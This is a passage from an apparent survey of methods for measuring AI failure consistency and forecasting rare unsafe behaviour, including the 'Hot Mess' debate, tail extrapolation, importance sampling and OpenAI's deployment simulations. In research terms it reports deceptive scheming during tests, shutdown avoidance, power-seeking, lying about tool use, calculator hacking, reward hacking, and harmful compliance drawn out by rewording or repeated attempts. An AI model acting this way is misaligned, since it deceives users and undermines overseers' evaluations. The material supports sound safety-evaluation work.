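Yes/no outcomes give a simpler result. If the agent succeeds with probability p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence on a single task is p. Over many tasks, it is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. This is the chance that the agent would succeed if it repeated the task from one of its failed runs, chosen at random.

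This makes it possible to estimate the ratio for experiments that never reported it. Devstral-2's scores from five coding runs per task in nano-agent imply an error-incoherence of 15% to 20%. Scores from three runs per task on Toolathlon, the office-work benchmark that Lee analysed, imply about 10%. By this measure, most failures in both experiments were systematic, although yes/no scoring treats all wrong results as identical.

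Multiple-choice questions make it possible to tell one wrong answer from another. With squared error, the ratio becomes the chance that two runs give different answers, divided by twice the error rate. A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0%, and one that spreads its answers evenly over three wrong options scores 33%. Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version of the decomposition for their main results, and the squared-error version showed similar trends.

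### Longer runs and less consistent errors

The study tested frontier reasoning models from summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and the coding tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Each model attempted every question or task at least 30 times. On the coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test separately, so an agent that passed most of a task's tests got most of the credit.

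The 30 answers to each science or exam question came from ten prompts, each with a different set of worked examples before the question. The researchers sampled three answers from each prompt. The variance of the 30 answers therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as sampling noise, unlike the within-task variance of identical runs.

Error-incoherence rose with length on every task and for every model, whether the researchers measured length in reasoning tokens or in the agent's actions. They call this their most robust finding.

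Models think longer about harder questions, so length may only be a marker of difficulty. Difficulty can raise or lower error-incoherence. If an agent always solves nine of ten easy tasks and always fails the tenth, its error-incoherence is 0%. If it solves each of ten harder tasks half the time, its error-incoherence rises to 50%, but if it solves each of ten very hard tasks only a tenth of the time, it falls to 10%.

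To control for question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those shorter and those longer than the median for that question, so the same questions appear in both halves. On GPQA, accuracy was nearly the same in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. Coding runs with more actions than the median for their task showed the same pattern. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain these gaps.

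The split still doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. A run may be long because the model made an unusual step early on and then struggled to recover. Or perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can lead to almost any answer. In that case the pattern would come from the questions and be weak evidence about the character of the models.

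The closest thing to an experiment on length gave the opposite result. Users can set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that having more room to think helps models backtrack and correct their errors. So an unusually long run seems to be a symptom of trouble, and operators have no reason to expect that cutting a model's thinking short will make its behaviour steadier.

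Combining answers reduced variance much more reliably. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.4, averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 80% to 33%. Averaging only works if nothing is done until all the answers are in, so it can't help an agent that has already paid a refund.

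### Mixed results on model size

More consistent errors in larger models would support the picture of advanced AI competently pursuing a wrong goal. The evidence from real language models is mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the groups with short reasoning. They had higher error-incoherence on the group with the longest reasoning, because their bias shrank faster than their variance. Error-incoherence on that group also tended to rise with model size for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

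In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with model size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the fifth. RobertM thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that two of its three comparisons show a robust increase in incoherence with intelligence, but neither measured the behaviour of a working language model. One was an opinion survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently they pursue a single set of goals. The raters judged the smarter entities less coherent.

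In the other comparison, Hägele and colleagues trained very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

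The experiment gives only limited support for that inference. The networks always chose the most likely next token, so two runs from the same starting point would have been the same apart from rounding. The variance was between 4,096 different starting points, not between repeated runs. The smaller networks also tended to get stuck partway, which lowered their variance. RobertM adds that the small networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it. Their bias is therefore not evidence about whether a capable system would aim at the wrong target.

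Sohl-Dickstein defends the general approach by pointing to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its error that often extend from toy systems to large models. He expects such measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He may be right about the method, but a trend must be consistent before anyone can extend it, and this one varies between experiments.

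### What the ratio leaves out

The most damaging criticism is of the measure itself. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is at least 99.9%, yet it almost never makes a mistake, and that number doesn't show that it is too muddled to pursue a goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

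The yes/no formula shows that this is more than a contrived case. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on each task has an error-incoherence of 99.9%. If an agent's remaining failures are spread evenly over its tasks, the ratio approaches 100% as the agent improves. An increase in the ratio could mean that an agent is getting more erratic, or only that it has stopped making the mistakes it used to repeat.

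Sohl-Dickstein accepts the arithmetic but answers that the hypothetical model would still be much better than one with mostly systematic errors. Any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time. He makes an exception for harmful goals that developers train into the model by mistake.

The first half of this answer follows from the definition, at least for outcomes that differ visibly, but the half about time doesn't, because error-incoherence compares the final outcomes of separate runs. An agent could pick a different harmful aim in each run and pursue it single-mindedly until the run ended. Its results would vary widely, but each run would be as dangerous as one by a coherent agent. Some good strategies also require variation. A skilled poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a measure that compares outcomes across hands would count the bluffing as scatter.

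RobertM complains that the study "basically assumes away" deceptive AI systems, which behave well to gain trust and later act against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a schemer fits the framework well, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. This is true once the schemer acts, but during testing it would give the right answers on purpose, and its few errors would be ordinary slips. A low bias score in tests therefore can't distinguish a schemer that is waiting from an agent with no hidden aim.

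High bias need not involve a goal. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time. Questions with fixed answers mostly reveal such errors, including the repeated wrong answers Mehta found on HotpotQA. RobertM distinguishes bias caused by lack of ability from bias caused by propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it is able to do otherwise. Only the second resembles the misaligned goals the study set out to assess.

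The two sides also disagree about what to expect in theory. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are by nature dynamical systems, which move from state to state without aiming at anything, and that almost no such systems are optimisers. Critics respond that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says that developers have to work for every useful property, including pursuing a goal effectively and having the right goal. He says AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no meaningful effort to influence how the remaining error divides between bias and variance. Neither argument establishes whether bias or variance will shrink faster.

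In a reply to RobertM's critique, the research team conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. They said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and distinguished it from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript resemble each other.

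The revisions partly followed that reply. The paper's abstract now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". The accompanying blog post now describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, rather than simply "evidence", and includes a new item on the framework's limits. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said the team wrote much more hastily than the paper. The abstract still contains the main conclusion, a prediction that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

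Another forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about length but objects that a single ratio combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and remedies.

### Safety answers that change between runs

Variance matters differently when the question is whether a model will do something dangerous. Hägele and colleagues also used Model-Written Evals, a set of questions on topics such as self-preservation and whether a model would accept changes to its training goals. They sampled 30 answers to each question, in multiple-choice form and as free text. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every sample. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest. For the free-text answers, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its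 meaning and measured how far apart the answers were. With a few exceptions, the spread grew as the models reasoned for longer.

With 30 answers, an evaluator can at least see that the model has no settled response to that wording, but what a model says about disconnection is weak evidence of what it would do.

Refusals of harmful requests raise the same issue. Suppose one model refuses each of 100 dangerous requests 95% of the time, while a second always refuses 95 of them and always complies with the other five. Both comply in 5% of runs. If refusal is the right outcome, error-incoherence is 95% for the first model and 0% for the second, so the first model's failures look accidental and the second's look systematic.

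The accident-prone model, which has a 5% chance of complying with each request, is far more useful to a person who keeps trying. With 20 independent attempts at each request, the chance that it complies at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so it would comply with about 64 of the 100 requests. The second model would still comply with only five. Testing each request once would turn up about five failures in either model. Those are all of the second model's weak points but only a random sample of the first's, so a developer who fixed only those in the first model would leave the other 95 as weak as before.

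Testing at temperature 0 can hide the problem, for the reason Miller illustrated with true/false questions. If a refusal depends on a single token, the first model would refuse all 100 requests nearly every time. Its failures would appear only after release at a higher temperature.

### Telling accidents from systematic failure

High spread among failures is good evidence that another attempt could have ended differently. It favours remedies such as retries, averaging and a check before any step that the agent can't undo. It is much weaker evidence of intent. An agent that deliberately deletes a customer's records in one of every 100 identical runs has an error-incoherence of 99%, the same as an agent that deletes them by mistake at the same rate.

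If repeated runs of a task cluster around a wrong outcome, the cause is stable and more runs won't correct it. The cause may lie in the agent, the instructions or the grading. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps. The first is between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their own experiments, which used answer keys and unit tests. But they worry that it will come to dominate as models become more capable if developers specify the objective badly, so they argue for more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its developers assign rewards.

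An operator has to change the task to find out which cause is at work. Suppose a refund agent overpays by $10 in every run, which gives it an error-incoherence of zero whatever the cause. If it stops when the operator adds the refund policy to its instructions, it probably lacked information. If it already has the policy and overpays only when the customer can leave a rating, it is more likely to be pursuing good ratings at the company's expense.

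## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Safety tests usually cover hundreds or thousands of queries, while the most popular language models answer billions a day. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*).

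A test without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and some common error bars don't give even that. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) includes a tool-use task in which a scheduler that chose its steps at random had exactly a 1 in 70 chance of success. It failed all 256 times, which should happen about 2.5% of the time. Resampling those results gave an interval of zero width, because they included no successes to draw. The Wilson interval reached 1.48%, just above the true success rate of 1.43%.

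To get an estimate instead of a limit, researchers can measure how close the model came to failing and extrapolate, or they can make the failure more common and correct for that afterwards.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the test queries that came closest to producing the behaviour. They start from a query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. A single refusal doesn't reveal whether the model would comply once in a thousand tries or once in a billion, but p does. For n queries in use, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they define three measures of risk:

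- Worst-query risk is the highest of the n probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers each query once.

The riskiest queries often account for most of the danger, so the forecast concentrates on the upper tail of p. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score is −2.44 for a p of 0.001%, −1.93 for 0.1% and 0.37 for 50%. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that in the upper tail

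log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest test scores by least squares. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, has a straight-line tail of this kind.

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

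−log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The last line of the paper's derivation has log n − b where the formula here has log n + b. The minus sign appears to be an error. Schwarzer and Niekum use the same method and give a plus sign. The forecast score converts back to an elicitation probability through p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.1%, the tenth highest is 0.001%, and the eight in between lie on the same line. The usual estimate of S at the i-th highest of M scores is i/(M + 1), which gives 1/1,001 for the highest and 10/1,001 for the tenth. The logarithms of these shares differ by 2.30 and the scores by 0.51, so a is −4.51 and b is −15.62. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51 and Q(n) is −(11.51 − 15.62)/(−4.51), or −0.91, which corresponds to a p of 8.3%.

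| Queries | Score of the riskiest query | Elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.93 | 0.1% | 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.42 | 1.6% | 10^−1.8 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.91 | 8.3% | 10^−1.08 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.40 | 22% | 10^−0.65 |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.6. With the sign as printed, the forecast would be 99.8% for 100,000 queries and 99.3% for 1,000 queries, even though the developer has just measured 0.1% for 1,000.

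The same line gives the other two measures. About one query in 32 million would have a p above 50%. If the line also holds for less risky queries, the chance of at least one bad output in 100,000 queries is nearly 60%, even though the riskiest of them produces one only 8% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous.

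### How close the forecasts came

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They split the queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, so the forecasts were tested on new queries from the same generator, not on live traffic. For worst-query and aggregate risk, the target behaviour was one fixed harmful sentence per question. For behaviour frequency, it was a single key word in that sentence, given the words before it. They could calculate the probability of either target from token probabilities, without sampling any outputs. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

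For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, an approach they call the log-normal method. The errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Measure | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, mean error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
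| Behaviour frequency, mean error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, mean error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line is clearly better, especially for behaviour frequency, but an error of 1.7 still means missing by a factor of about 50. However, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more. A developer who relies on one such forecast will therefore probably get a usable answer, but there is a real chance that it will be too inaccurate to use.

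The mean error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% were accurate to within a factor of ten.

Testing for one fixed sentence misses the many other wordings a harmful answer could use. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The mean error for worst-query risk was only 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in use. This was probably an easier problem, because the probabilities were much higher and the deployments had at most 10,000 queries. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast correctly predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases.

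The power-seeking experiment involved ordinary users instead of attackers. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its own weights or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency offers a choice between analysing data for its existing policies and creating new policies, and the second option counts as power-seeking. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option.

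Over all three kinds of question, the mean error for worst-query risk was 0.06 for the straight line and 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned option the more likely one, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28. These errors are much smaller than those in the misuse results, but the scales aren't comparable, because a model choosing between two options often gives each a sizeable probability, which leaves little room for an error of several powers of ten. Forecasting how many system prompts would lead the model to the misaligned answer was harder. The straight line had a mean error of 1.05, or a factor of 11, and the log-normal method missed by a factor of more than 10,000. In one test, which combined answers over random sets of ten questions, the two methods had similar errors.

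Even a perfect forecast here would predict only which answers the model picks from a list. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these answers might not reflect its behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

### When the highest scores mislead

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, that the tail is straight, and that users don't adapt their queries to the model. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the others hold.

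Even a single source of queries can mislead if it contains a dangerous kind that is too rare to appear in the test, because the line then describes only the other queries. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that must never reveal a password. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

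Another test used real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The behaviour being forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

These results are more worrying because the method normally errs in the other direction. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the tail is straight, fitting ten points with the usual estimate of S makes forecasts too high on average. This is consistent with the 34% rate of underestimates in the misuse experiments. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of their paper, calls this the "safety-favorable direction". However, a missing kind of query can more than cancel this upward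 bias.

If the tail curves so that dangerous scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, the forecast is too low, and if they become rare faster, it is too high. Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee that the tail is already straight at the thousandth query. The slope is also uncertain because the line is fitted to only ten points. In the invented example, a line through the same top score but 30% steeper would forecast 4% for 100,000 queries, while one 30% shallower would forecast 20%. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three powers of ten, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six.

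Users who adapt create a different problem, because they look for the dangerous queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, none of which used tricks to get past a model's safeguards. Rewording alone often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request, it raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Users can also succeed by repeating the same request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the original requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples.

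Schwarzer and Niekum address the problem of missing queries by fine-tuning the model so that its worst scores are easier to predict from a small sample. They argue that no forecasting method based only on common prompts can succeed if the model's scores on those prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones. In the password experiment, fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

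This kind of training needs safeguards because it can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In a version without protection against this, the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. The training can also teach a model to avoid the measured failure without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

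### Making the failure more common

Jones and colleagues' method deals with behaviour that is rare because few queries provoke it. Behaviour can also be rare for a fixed query, because the model produces it only once in many thousands of runs. Measuring such a small p by repeated sampling is expensive, and importance sampling can reduce the cost. The evaluator samples from a less safe model and gives each harmful output a weight:

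weight = (probability of the output under the real model) / (its probability under the less safe model).

Dividing the sum of these weights by the total number of samples gives an unbiased estimate of p for the real model, provided that the less safe model can produce every harmful output the real one can. Suppose the less safe model gives harmful answers in 50 of 500 samples, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the real model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

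The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes importance sampling over a model's inputs, and Angell and colleagues apply the method to outputs. They create the less safe model by altering the internal activations associated with refusal, then blend it with the original to keep it from differing too much. Their estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The direct counts used 10,000 samples per query, so they can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000.

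Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen queries, and the forecasts were close. But they split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, so almost every unseen query closely resembled one in the test set. Forecasting the worst case for such queries is much easier than forecasting the effect of a new kind of request.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, mixed the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They measured how often various mixtures complied with a harmful request and found that the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model grew. They then extended the line to estimate the rate for the unmixed original. Among requests that the original had refused 100 times in a row, the method identified those it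 would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs as well as direct sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer runs. This comparison did not test whether the estimated rates were accurate.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested calibration more directly. Their method compares a model before and after safety training, then reverses and exaggerates the change until failures become common, and estimates the rare failure rate from a single batch of outputs. In one case, developers had trained a model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing, and 2,000 direct runs typically contained no failure. Across 41 such targets, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. For rates as low as 1 in 100,000, the method needed at most about 1,000 labelled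 runs, plus a scan that took little compute and required no labels.

Reichherzer and colleagues note that developers still mostly count failures directly. For its safety report on the o1 model, OpenAI used a monitor to look for deception in answers to 100,000 prompts and flagged 0.17%. Its report on GPT-6 Astra gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review, which doesn't show how rare such attempts are.

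All these methods can miss a failure that the less safe model doesn't share. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a model that calls users "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" ten times in a million. If the less safe version says only "numbskull", extrapolation will put the rate of insults at one in a million instead of 11 in a million. For the same reason, an importance-sampling estimate can look stable while it omits most of the risk.

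### Rare failures in long agent runs

Long runs make importance sampling harder because a run's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the real model were 1% more likely than the less safe model to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the run's weight would be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few runs with enormous weights can then determine the whole estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the less safe model to make the event common without drifting too far from the original at any step.

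The researchers tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting training. The accuracy results are unusually trustworthy because the researchers could establish each event's true probability independently. But the models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were things like the appearance of particular tokens, so the method is still far from being able to estimate how often an agent would delete a database.

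*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from statistical physics and explores variations of whole outputs, favouring those closer to the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it never found them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without a second model. Their method pauses during generation and shifts more of the sampling to the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. If one run in 100 reaches a risky point, and one in 100 of those goes on to fail, measuring the two steps separately takes far less computation than waiting for a 1 in 10,000 event. An agent's tools complicate this, because an evaluator who restarts a run from the middle must also restore the files and databases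 to their state at that moment.

Angell and colleagues left reasoning models and multi-turn conversations to future work. They expect importance sampling to extend to conversations if a simulated user supplies the replies. Only the model's tokens would need weights, since the simulated user behaves the same way with either model. The rates would depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

Evaluators can also concentrate on risky situations instead of risky outputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures cluster in particular parts of the input space. Its method learns where they cluster, samples mostly from there and reweights the results. It also includes some ordinary inputs to keep the weights from growing too large. Stratified sampling is a simpler method, in which evaluators test each kind of situation separately and weight the results by how often that situation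 occurs in real use. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) notes that engineers already use adaptive versions of both methods to study rare structural failures, but that the work it cites doesn't cover language-model agents. It argues that evaluators of agents should also shift their testing towards high-risk areas as results come in.

Suppose that one refund request in 10,000 involves two merged customer accounts, and that the agent deletes the wrong records in one of every 1,000 such cases. Merged accounts then cause one wrong deletion per 10 million requests, which random testing would almost never catch. An evaluator who ran the agent 3,000 times on merged accounts alone would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong deletion, but would only know to run this test if someone already suspected merged accounts. The test also doesn't show that other requests are safe. Even 3,000 clean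 runs on other requests would be compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would cause about 10,000 times as many deletions as merged accounts do.

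## Forecasts compared with behaviour in real use

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of rare behaviour against new test queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI predicted how often each new model would misbehave in 20 different ways with real ChatGPT users, and later counted how often it did. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 predictions were within a factor of two of the observed rate. Overall, though, the predictions were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the one before it.

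### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Before the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI made the forecasts from records of people talking to GPT-5.2. The researchers picked user messages at random from these records and deleted everything after each one. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for the 20 behaviours, and the share of replies that showed a behaviour became the forecast for it. After the release, the same grader applied the same instructions to GPT-5.4's real conversations.

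Eleven of the behaviours are kinds of content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. One of them, calculator hacking, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, programmers' use of the models through other software, and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat much better than agent work.

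The study generates only one new reply per conversation, so it samples a huge number of situations once each, whereas most experiments on repeated runs put an agent through a few hundred tasks several times. This design is better for forecasting because past conversations come close to a random draw from real use, which is the hardest to meet of the four conditions for treating a frequency as a probability. But one reply per conversation can't show how much replies to the same message would vary, or whether a user who asked for another reply would get the same misbehaviour again.

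The researchers registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main analysis uses the April predictions. The team could not have fitted these to the results, but they aren't pre-release forecasts. The March predictions were less accurate. The team made its predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

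### How close the forecasts came

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, ordered from the most accurate forecast to the least. The last column gives the factor by which each forecast was off.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
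| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools. The rate tripled with the new model, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. For calculator hacking, it predicted a fall of about 85%, but the real rate tripled. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The forecast was too low for eight of the eleven kinds of disallowed content, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

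A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about which behaviours will become more common than about their exact rates. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). When behaviours that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover are included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

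Thirteen large changes is a small sample, and three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed were about extremism. Every model scored 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. Both methods did little better than chance on smaller changes. Of the 14 comparisons in which the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation got 8 right and Challenging Prompts 9.

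Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will score well. On the published GPT-5.4 rates for 20 behaviours, the simulation's correlation is 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The typical (geometric mean) miss is also nearly the same, a factor of 1.75 for the simulation and 1.8 for the old rates.

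The team's own test of this comparison used a score that measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were correct. When the rates are small, a forecast p for a real rate q costs about

q log(q/p) − q + p

more than a perfect forecast would. This penalises errors on common behaviours heavily. With rates per 100,000, the 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts costs 104, while the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking costs only 73. The simulation scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average.

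With fabricated facts excluded from that average, the simulation would have come out ahead. It also led at first with them included, because someone had typed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Neither that lead nor the deficit after the typo was fixed was large enough to rule out chance. The simulation did score better than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't count this as confirmation either, because it had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

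The simulation came closer to the true rate than the old model's rate did for only three of the nine behaviours whose rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but for eight of the eleven that changed more. Williams and colleagues think the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when the true rate barely changes. If so, a developer could take only the predicted change from the simulation and apply it to the old model's real rate. For the nine behaviours with the necessary figures, this would have cut the typical error from 1.5 to 1.4, compared with 1.6 for the old rates alone. Nine behaviours are too few to show that the correction works in general, but trying it takes little extra work.

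### Behaviours nobody had listed

A forecast of this kind covers only the behaviours on its list, so the researchers also had an automated auditor search the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that the auditor would have found calculator hacking before release.

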